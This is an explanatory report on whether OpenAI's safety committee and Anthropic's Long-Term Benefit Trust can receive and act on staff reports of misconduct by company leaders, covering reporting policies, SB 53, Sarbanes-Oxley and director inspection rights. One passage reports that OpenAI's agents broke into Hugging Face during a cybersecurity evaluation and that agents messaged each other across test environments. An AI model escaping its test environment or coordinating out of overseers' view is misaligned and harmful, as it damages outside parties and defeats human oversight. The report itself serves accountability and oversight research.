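# AI lab safety committees and trusts as recipients of reports about leadership

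## What OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust are

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are bodies outside management that oversee two leading AI developers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The committee is a small group of directors who oversee safety at OpenAI and can require the company to delay or halt a model's release. The trust is a legal entity under Delaware law. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

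When OpenAI set up its safety committee and Anthropic its trust, the companies described these bodies in terms of model safety and public benefit, and neither mentioned complaints from staff. But an employee who believes the chief executive has done wrong has few places to report it inside the company, and these two bodies are the obvious candidates. A report about leadership is an allegation of wrongdoing by a chief executive, founder or other senior officer, such as breaking the company's own rules, deceiving the board or misusing a model.

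### Stockholders, directors and the management line

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. The board of directors chooses the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. The chief executive and the rest of the leadership team hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic described roughly this structure in 2023, when it announced the trust, and said that the main mechanisms of accountability push a board toward the stockholders' financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock.

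A board committee is a group of directors who handle one part of the board's work, such as auditing the accounts, setting executive pay or overseeing safety. It has whatever authority the full board gives it, and the board can usually take that authority back unless an outside agreement prevents it. A committee can therefore have a great deal of authority over one subject without having any say in who runs the company.

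Both OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 and gave it as the reason for adding a trust.

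Complaints from staff normally go up the management line to a manager, then to the personnel department or the company's lawyers. That works fairly well for a complaint about a colleague but badly for one about the chief executive, because everyone who would receive, investigate and decide on it depends on the chief executive for a job. The recipient therefore has to be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, and preferably someone who can dismiss the chief executive, directly or indirectly. In most companies, only the board qualifies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each supplemented the board, in quite different ways.

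### The committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. Its board created the safety committee on 28 May 2024, six months after the chief executive, Sam Altman, was briefly dismissed. Earlier that month, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike had left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike, as he left, accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

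The first version of the committee would have been a poor place to bring an accusation against Altman, because he sat on it. OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of alignment science. Altman and employees who worked under him therefore made up six of the nine members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to produce its first set. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

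On 16 September 2024 the company published the outcome of the 90-day review and reorganized the committee. Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members. Fortune (2024) described the committee's powers as growing from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) was a little more guarded. It said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and mentioned the authority to delay a release in the same sentence, which left it unclear whether the four members could delay a model if the other directors objected.

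In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and the safety committee moved to the nonprofit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reviewed the plan and set conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the company. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the memorandum gives the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, and to halt the release of a model that would otherwise meet the company's own safety thresholds. Kolter told reporters that the agreements largely confirmed authorities the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). Even if so, the memorandum matters because it puts what had been the company's own description of its committee into an agreement with a state official.

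Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, though he may attend its meetings as an observer. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced a fifth committee member, Paul Christiano, who is also a Foundation director and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the committee's job is to oversee risk management at OpenAI, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. As of his appointment, the committee's members are Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

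### The trust, 2021 to 2026

The idea for Anthropic's trust is older than OpenAI's committee. Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. In 2023, at the close of a later funding round, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock has negligible economic value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors.

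That October, three of the lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust". Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, whereas the trustees of a purpose trust manage it to achieve a stated aim, in this case the same aim as the company's. The trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust's share to four.

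Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a search of about a year. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures and Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Only Shah, the chair, remains from the original five.

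The membership of Anthropic's trust changed in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive, which bears on how separate the trust is from the company. The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of 21 October 2026: Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The fifth seat was vacant.

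The trustees are separate from the directors they choose. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) listed the board's members as of 7 October 2026. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, held the two seats filled by common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred investors' seat. According to loops, the agreement governing the trust was unpublished, so outsiders knew its terms mainly from what Anthropic and its lawyers had chosen to describe.

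Three weeks later Anthropic filed to sell stock to the public. It priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported that the sale, which closed on 20 November, covered 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion. The trust kept its four seats after the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the sale, provided for a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders set up. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Other employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. Those matters may still be important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document to mean that founders and employees together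 can overrule the trust.

### Two chains of authority

The board of the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them. (The campaign Not For Private Gain describes the right to appoint as exclusive and the right to remove as non-exclusive.) The directors of OpenAI Group appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The safety committee is part of the Foundation's board. Its special authority covers safety procedures and model releases, but not hiring or firing anyone.

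Anthropic's trust elects the four Class T directors on the company's seven-member board, and the whole board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Electing directors gives the trust an indirect role in choosing the chief executive, a kind of role that OpenAI's safety committee does not have.

Another difference is that the members of OpenAI's committee are directors, so they attend board meetings, vote there and have the legal duties of directors. Three of them, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, sit on the boards of both OpenAI Group and the Foundation. An employee who confides in one of those three is telling someone who can raise the matter at the next meeting and vote on whether the chief executive stays. Kolter and Christiano can raise it at both boards but vote only at the Foundation's.

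Anthropic calls its trust "a different kind of stockholder". The trustees are not directors and have no vote on the chief executive. They can advise the board and the leadership, which Anthropic lists among the trust's functions. If the advice fails, they can only change the directors and hope that the new ones act. An employee who confides in a trustee is therefore at least one step further from a decision than one who confides in a director. However, trustees do not work alongside the chief executive on the board, and they hold no stock that a scandal could make worthless.

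### What a report might allege, and what its recipient would need

Accusations against the head of an AI company could take many forms. Three kinds test these bodies particularly hard.

The first is secret misuse of a powerful model. A leader with privileged access might use an unreleased system for private ends, or have a few loyal engineers train it to favour the leader's interests. This is clearly a safety and security matter, so it falls within the committee's subject. But the committee's best-known power is over releases, and someone misusing a model inside the company may not want to release it.

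Concealing safety findings from the board is a different kind of wrongdoing. For example, evaluators might find a dangerous capability and an executive might leave the result out of the directors' briefing. In 2024, OpenAI planned for company leadership to brief the committee on evaluations of major models. Stokel-Walker adds that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing model risks, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The people who decide on a release therefore also supply much of what the committee knows about it. If an executive concealed a finding, an employee's report might be the only way for the directors to learn that anything was missing.

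The third wrong is retaliation against staff, such as when a researcher objects to a launch and soon afterwards loses a job, a project or access to the computers needed for the work. Either body could decline such a report because it looks like an employment dispute. OpenAI gave its committee a remit covering the processes that guide model development and deployment. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trust to focus mainly on long-range issues and did not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions. But a dismissal can be the only visible sign of one of the other two wrongs, and a body that declines the report may never learn of that wrong.

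To deal with any of these, a recipient first needs a channel through which employees can reach it without going through the accused or the accused's subordinates. It needs information, preferably as a legal entitlement, since a leader under suspicion can stop volunteering it. Its members need enough financial, professional and personal independence from the accused to believe an unwelcome report. Because a bare allegation is rarely enough to act on, they also need the means to investigate, which in practice are lawyers, investigators, access to records and staff who will talk. Finally, they need the power to act on what they find, which could mean cutting off a person's access to a model within hours or dismissing someone, which at both companies takes a board vote.

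## How an employee's report can reach the committee or the trust

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published reporting rules give staff a way to report directly to the safety committee or the trust. At OpenAI, compliance staff may pass a report to the committee if they think it belongs there. At Anthropic, reports about breaches of one safety policy go to executives and then, in some form, to the board, and the policy does not name the trustees as recipients. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds further duties, as does the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has applied to Anthropic since it listed its shares.

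### OpenAI's hotline and policy on raising concerns

OpenAI (2026) says it started its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the board created the safety committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company pointed to both the hotline and the committee that June, when insiders called for better protection of whistleblowers. But staff who use the hotline reach OpenAI's Compliance team, not the committee.

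OpenAI (2026) sets out the rules in its Raising Concerns Policy, published in revised form on 12 January. Compliance runs the hotline, tracks each report and oversees its review. Staff can also take an allegation of misconduct to a manager, the personnel or legal department, or the security investigators. The list of suggested recipients includes no director or board committee.

The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An "AI Safety Concern" is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

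OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to investigators, who collect documents and interview those involved. The investigators then take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome and any discipline. The person who reported should normally get an update within 30 days. The company may also notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegation is. The procedure does not mention the safety committee.

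An employee's report can reach the safety committee through OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns. Compliance discusses the concern with experts in the subject, and the matter can end there if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with it. Otherwise, Compliance may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the safety committee, "as appropriate". The aim is to make sure that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation.

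This division works badly for accusations against a leader. Suppose an employee believes that Altman deliberately kept a dangerous test result from the directors. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, which could go to the safety committee, but it lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which could go to the audit committee. The more clearly the employee alleges bad intent, the less likely the report is to follow the only route that mentions the safety committee. OpenAI's examples of misconduct also include retaliation, improper access to systems and personal use of company property, so secret misuse of a model would probably count as misconduct too. Compliance could still inform both committees, but the policy does not require it to inform either.

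The written policy also has no specific rule for an accusation against the chief executive. The conflict check should keep a case away from an investigator who is personally involved, but it does not determine who should receive the findings when the accused answers only to the board. A sensible compliance officer would presumably go to the directors, but the policy does not require this, so it depends on the officer's judgment and courage.

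An employee could avoid the sorting by writing to a director, such as D'Angelo or Seligman. This seems compatible with the policy, since OpenAI invites staff to raise misconduct "in the manner most comfortable to you". But the hotline lets Compliance ask an anonymous reporter further questions without learning who they are, and a private letter to a director doesn't allow this unless the employee arranges a way to do it.

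### Anthropic's procedure for reporting noncompliance

Anthropic's main published procedure is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current on 2 December. Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. Anthropic promises them a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.

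The company commits to investigating promptly, correcting any confirmed breach and keeping a record. It also gives the board quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, whether or not it has substantiated them. This is firmer than OpenAI's policy, under which directors may hear of a report only if somebody decides they should. But the company's updates could be short summaries written by management, and its policy does not require it to give directors the original reports.

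Anthropic will tell the board promptly if its investigation finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. If the report accuses the chief executive, Dario Amodei, people who work for him may therefore have to confirm the allegation before the board gets prompt notice. Until then, the directors could wait up to three months for the next update, which Amodei, as a director, would normally receive too.

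If a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the policy requires at least one recipient to be a board member. It has no similar provision for the chief executive.

*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an early commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, shows how this worked in late 2025. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She is a director, so this meets the later policy's requirement for a recipient on the board. She is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee's report accusing him would have gone to Kaplan by default, or to Daniela Amodei if it also accused Kaplan.

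The procedure is also narrow. As AIWI points out, it covers suspected breaches of the scaling policy and leaves other violations of law and other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Some accusations against a leader would clearly qualify. For example, the scaling policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share each Risk Report (the company's periodic assessment of its models' dangers) and internal feedback on it with the board and the trust, so withholding that feedback would be a breach.

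Secret misuse of a model is less certain to break a commitment. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry include preventing insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around limits on how they use powerful models, but Anthropic's own plan is to use AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders. Unless Anthropic has separately forbidden the conduct, an employee might struggle to say which commitment the chief executive had broken.

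Besides the anonymous procedure, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The page does not mention the trustees as recipients of reports through any of these channels. The scaling policy entitles them to regular briefings on matters related to Risk Reports, but these briefings are not a channel for complaints.

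An employee could write to a trustee, but it is unclear what would happen next. None of these procedures commits the trustees to acknowledge a letter, protect the writer's identity or send the matter to a director. They also do not settle whether an employee may share confidential documents with a trustee as freely as with a manager or director. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses against people who raise safety concerns helps somewhat, but confidentiality is a separate obligation.

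### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its internal reporting rules apply to developers of the most powerful models if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic both qualify.

The law protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who finds that someone has altered a test result is probably covered, but an executive's assistant who finds the same thing probably is not. California's general whistleblower law, however, protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of law.

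The company must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Violations of the act include more ordinary wrongdoing, such as failing to follow the company's own published safety framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Telling the public that a model had passed a test it had failed could therefore be a violation, but hiding the result only from the directors might not be, unless that also broke the framework.

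The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it or its response with that person.

That exception removes the company's duty to inform the accused, but it does not expressly forbid the company from doing so. It also applies only to the people accused. An accused chief executive's deputies, co-founders and relatives would still receive the report if they are officers or directors. If an anonymous reporter works in a small team, one of these recipients may be able to guess who wrote the report from the details alone.

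Anthropic's trustees are neither officers nor directors of the company, so Anthropic could comply with the quarterly duty without telling them anything. The directors elected by the trust would receive the reports and might tell the trustees about an accusation. The trust's rights to information determine whether those directors have to do so, or are even free to.

The same wording causes a less obvious problem at OpenAI. The quarterly reports must go to the directors of the company that develops the models. If that company is OpenAI Group, as seems likely, three members of the safety committee are entitled to the reports because they sit on its board. The law would not require anyone to send the reports to Kolter or Christiano, who are only observers on that board.

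An employee who goes to the trust first may also give up the protection from retaliation that the same report to a manager would have had. SB 53 protects covered employees when they make qualifying disclosures to the attorney general, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A director could plausibly count as someone with authority over staff, but a trustee fits the list poorly because trustees do not manage Anthropic or its employees.

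Company promises only partly fill this gap. As AIWI argues in a commentary on OpenAI's earlier policy, internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they explicitly do so, and standard American employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion to dismiss people. AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. This does not prove that internal reporting causes more retaliation, since most whistleblowers report internally first and an employer can hardly punish a report it does not know about, but it shows why anonymity matters when the accused controls people's jobs.

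SB 53's duties apply to both companies regardless of their published policies, but those policies leave some uncertainty about how the companies carry out the law. OpenAI mentions SB 53 only when it lists outside authorities that staff may approach, such as California's attorney general. It promises a notice when it finishes reviewing an anonymous safety concern, but does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, but its published anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. The framework and the scaling policy overlap, but it is unclear whether the channel also takes reports about the framework.

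### The audit committee's complaint procedure

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The committee must also give employees a way to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

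This has applied to Anthropic since its listing and, unlike the scaling policy, gives staff a procedure that a committee of directors must establish. Audit committee members must be independent of management, although a newly listed company has up to a year to comply fully. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from October 2026, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust's power over the board. That status exempts it from some requirements for independent committees, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee.

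The procedure would suit an allegation that the chief executive had told staff to record revenue early, hidden a large debt or lied to the company's auditors. It would not obviously suit secret misuse of a model, concealment of safety findings or retaliation against a researcher, because none of these is in itself an accounting matter.

Some cases are borderline. If a founder used millions of dollars' worth of the company's computing power for a private project, the accounts might misstate what the money had paid for, and an employee could reasonably complain to the audit committee. But in 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that poor cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds was a failure of internal accounting controls, ruling that the term refers to financial accounting. The case concerned a different provision that uses the same phrase, but by the judge's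 reasoning, weak controls on who can use a model would not count either.

False statements to investors about safety are another borderline case. They could amount to securities fraud, and a separate part of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report it. But section 301 requires the audit committee to accept only complaints about the three subjects it names, not every allegation of fraud. Anthropic's committee can choose to accept a wider range, as many companies do through a single hotline for all complaints.

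### Other bodies with safety in their remit

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. The committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The scaling policy refers to the board as a whole and does not make this committee a recipient of staff reports. The committee may still be the most promising place at Anthropic to take an accusation against Dario Amodei, because both members are outside management, vote on who runs the company, and were elected by the trust.

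OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of employees who review risk assessments under the Preparedness Framework and advise the company's leadership. Compliance can send it a safety concern, so it is a formal recipient in that limited sense. Its expertise could help establish whether a test result was missing or wrong. But its members work under the chief executive, so it is a poor judge of an accusation against him.

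The Mission Advisory Council's role is less clear. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council, the Safety Advisory Group and the safety committee as bodies responsible for overseeing safety. The letter does not explain who sits on the council or what it can do, and OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not mention it.

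In the table, "unknown" marks points that these policies and laws leave open.

| Recipient | Stated channel for staff reports | Anonymity | If the accusation is against the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No direct channel; Compliance may escalate a safety concern | Yes, through the Integrity Line | No specific rule |
| OpenAI's audit committee | No direct channel; the company may notify it of serious misconduct | Yes, through the Integrity Line | General conflict check; no specific rule |
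| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No direct channel; Compliance may escalate a safety concern | Yes, through the Integrity Line | No specific rule; members work under the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council | None in the policy on raising concerns | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Direct, for breaches of the scaling policy | Yes | No specific rule; the special arrangement covers only the officer |
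| Anthropic's board | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk | Yes, if the original report was anonymous | No rule in the scaling policy; SB 53 removes the duty to inform the accused |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | None in the scaling policy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's audit committee | Procedure required by law for accounting and auditing complaints | Yes, by law | Independent directors oversee the procedure; section 301 has no specific rule |
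| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None in the scaling policy or on the Transparency Hub | Unknown | Unknown |

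## What the committee and the trust are entitled to know

An employee's report is only an allegation until its recipient can check it against the company's records. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust can learn about their companies in three ways: management can choose to brief them, a document can oblige the company to disclose information, or they can demand it. When the chief executive is under suspicion, the right to demand records matters most. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, the strongest right of this kind belongs to individual directors. Three of the five members of OpenAI's committee have this right at the company that builds the models. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust have it, but the trustees don't.

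### What management chooses to tell them

OpenAI's committee relies heavily on company leadership to brief it on safety evaluations. In its 2024 update on safety practices, OpenAI also promised members regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and meetings with representatives of the safety and security teams. The update is an announcement, so it gives members nothing they could enforce. The meetings are probably the most useful for checking an accusation, since the people who ran a test might attend. But OpenAI did not promise that members could choose whom they met, or meet them without managers present.

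Briefings are arguably enough if the people receiving them are experts. Kolter and Christiano, as AI researchers, know which tests a model should have had, and Christiano listed expertise among the things he hoped to bring to the committee. Some evidence also suggests that asking questions works. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony from May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information or data had held up a release. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, and five part-time directors could hardly read every test log.

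However, this evidence comes from model releases, where management wants the committee's agreement and so has a reason to answer its questions. An accused executive has a reason to avoid those questions and may control the briefing. An expert would find it much harder to notice that a test was left out of the slides than to spot a weak result on them.

Something similar happened at Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder's suit against the directors to go ahead. The suit alleged that managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, while the board's minutes recorded only favourable news about food safety. The court faulted the directors for having no system of their own to monitor food safety. OpenAI is ahead of Blue Bell in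 having a safety committee, but if that committee relies on briefings, its minutes could also record only favourable news.

Briefings can also fail when leaders act in good faith, because they can only pass on what they know and recognize as important. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Staff had noticed in May that agents in separate test environments were messaging each other, and on 27 June responders connected suspicious activity with the evaluation but advised against stopping it as unnecessary. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

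Anthropic's trustees are probably less able than Kolter or Christiano to notice that a test is missing, so they depend even more on what the company has to hand over. The trustees include an economist, an astrophysicist, and the heads of a health charity and a think tank. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's registration statement that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

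### What the companies have to disclose

Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, Kolter, the safety committee's chair, may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He must receive everything regularly shared with the board, plus any other information it receives about the safety and security of AI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured almost the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

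Kolter's right to attend committee meetings could let him hear about an accusation against Altman even if Compliance never sent it to the safety committee. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to have an audit and risk committee, and this could happen there if that is the audit committee to which OpenAI may report serious misconduct.

Kolter is entitled only to what the directors receive. If the chief executive keeps a test result from the whole board, the company has not broken its promise to give Kolter the board's information. The promise also leaves out some accusations outside safety. A one-off memo to the directors about a researcher's dismissal might be neither regular information nor safety information, even if the researcher was dismissed for objecting to a launch. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but Kolter might not be able to sue personally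 because the parties are the attorney general and OpenAI.

Christiano has a weaker claim to the same information. At the restructuring, OpenAI said that all the nonprofit's directors would serve on the commercial board, some as observers (Route Fifty, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Christiano is one of these observers. He is also the second director outside the commercial board that California and Delaware required the nonprofit to have within a year. But the states guaranteed observation rights only to the committee's chair, so Christiano can attend and read only what the terms of his seat allow. Companies often reserve the right to exclude observers while lawyers are giving advice, which is when directors would probably discuss an accusation against the chief executive.

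In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises its trustees Risk Reports, internal feedback and briefings, which are one of the two main kinds of disclosure it owes the trust. The feedback is valuable because it could include objections from the staff who ran the evaluations. But an accused chief executive would be one of the officers responsible for sharing the feedback, and the company can rewrite the policy.

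The other kind is advance notice of certain corporate actions, which the trust receives under the company's certificate of incorporation. Morley and colleagues described these in 2023 as key actions by the board that could materially affect the business or its organization. The certificate was amended in September 2026, and loops gave two examples from that version: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The notice is presumably meant to give the trust time to stop the action through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary by the blog AI Lab Watch on an earlier version, mentions only five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half the votes.

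These notices would rarely reveal misconduct by a chief executive, because they cover transactions, not acts such as hiding a test result. The model-transfer notice is a partial exception. If a leader secretly gave a powerful model to an outside party, the company might have owed the trust a notice that it never sent. An employee's report could then alert the trustees to a specific breach to raise with the board.

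Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic made the trust agreement public on 26 October 2026, when it filed the agreement and five charter and bylaw documents with its registration statement. The company had to change its certificate again to create the Class F share, so the September wording on notices may have changed with the listing.

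### What a director can demand

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company objects, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, can order the company to open its records and attach conditions.

A leading case is *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group, and his investment firm was a large stockholder. After other directors worked on a major financial transaction without him, Kalisman sued for the company's records, including its lawyers' advice. The judge, Travis Laster, described a director's right to information as essentially unfettered and held that a company generally cannot withhold its lawyers' advice from a sitting director.

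Laster recognized three exceptions. The directors may have agreed to limits beforehand. The board may openly form a committee that excludes the director and has its own lawyers. Or the director and the company may already be so clearly opposed that the director can't reasonably expect to be a client of the company's lawyers.

This right makes D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman the best-placed members of OpenAI's committee. As directors of OpenAI Group, they can ask for the evaluation records instead of a summary, without the committee's approval. The inspection has to relate to their work as directors, but finding out whether the chief executive deceived the board surely does.

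Kolter and Christiano are in a different position because the Foundation and OpenAI Group are separate corporations. A Foundation director can inspect the Foundation's records, but OpenAI Group is more likely to hold the safety evaluations. The Foundation could demand records as a stockholder of OpenAI Group, but the Foundation itself would have to decide to do so, and it would get narrower access than a director has. Kolter and Christiano therefore depend for access on what the two organizations have agreed.

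The Support and Services Agreement, which the California Attorney General required, may be the most powerful of these agreements. Under it, OpenAI Group gives the nonprofit Foundation access, without charge, to the staff, advanced research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. On paper, the Foundation's board could therefore vote to send an investigator to speak to the evaluators.

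It is less clear how this would work in a dispute with the chief executive. The right belongs to the Foundation, not the committee, and Altman and most of the other directors sit on both boards. OpenAI has not published the agreement, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreement is about support for the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group's lawyers might argue that this does not extend to an inquiry into misconduct. The committee members would have a good reply, since overseeing the company's safety is part of how the nonprofit pursues its mission, but they would need a majority of the Foundation's board to agree.

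The committee also has some leverage. The memorandum promised it an effective right of approval over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, so it can withhold approval until it gets the data it wants. This leverage is much weaker if the accused has no pending request, for example because the model is already in use inside the company.

### What the trust can demand

The trust holds a share in Anthropic, so it can use a stockholder's inspection right under section 220(b). That right is much narrower than a director's. The stockholder must state a proper purpose and, if the purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, show a credible basis for suspecting it. A detailed letter from an evaluator might provide that basis.

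Delaware also narrowed the range of records that stockholders can inspect in March 2025. They can now normally see formal documents such as the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials that directors received for decisions they took, and annual financial statements. A court can order the company to produce more, but only if the stockholder proves a compelling need. These records could show that nobody told the directors about a dangerous result, but they would not normally contain the result itself.

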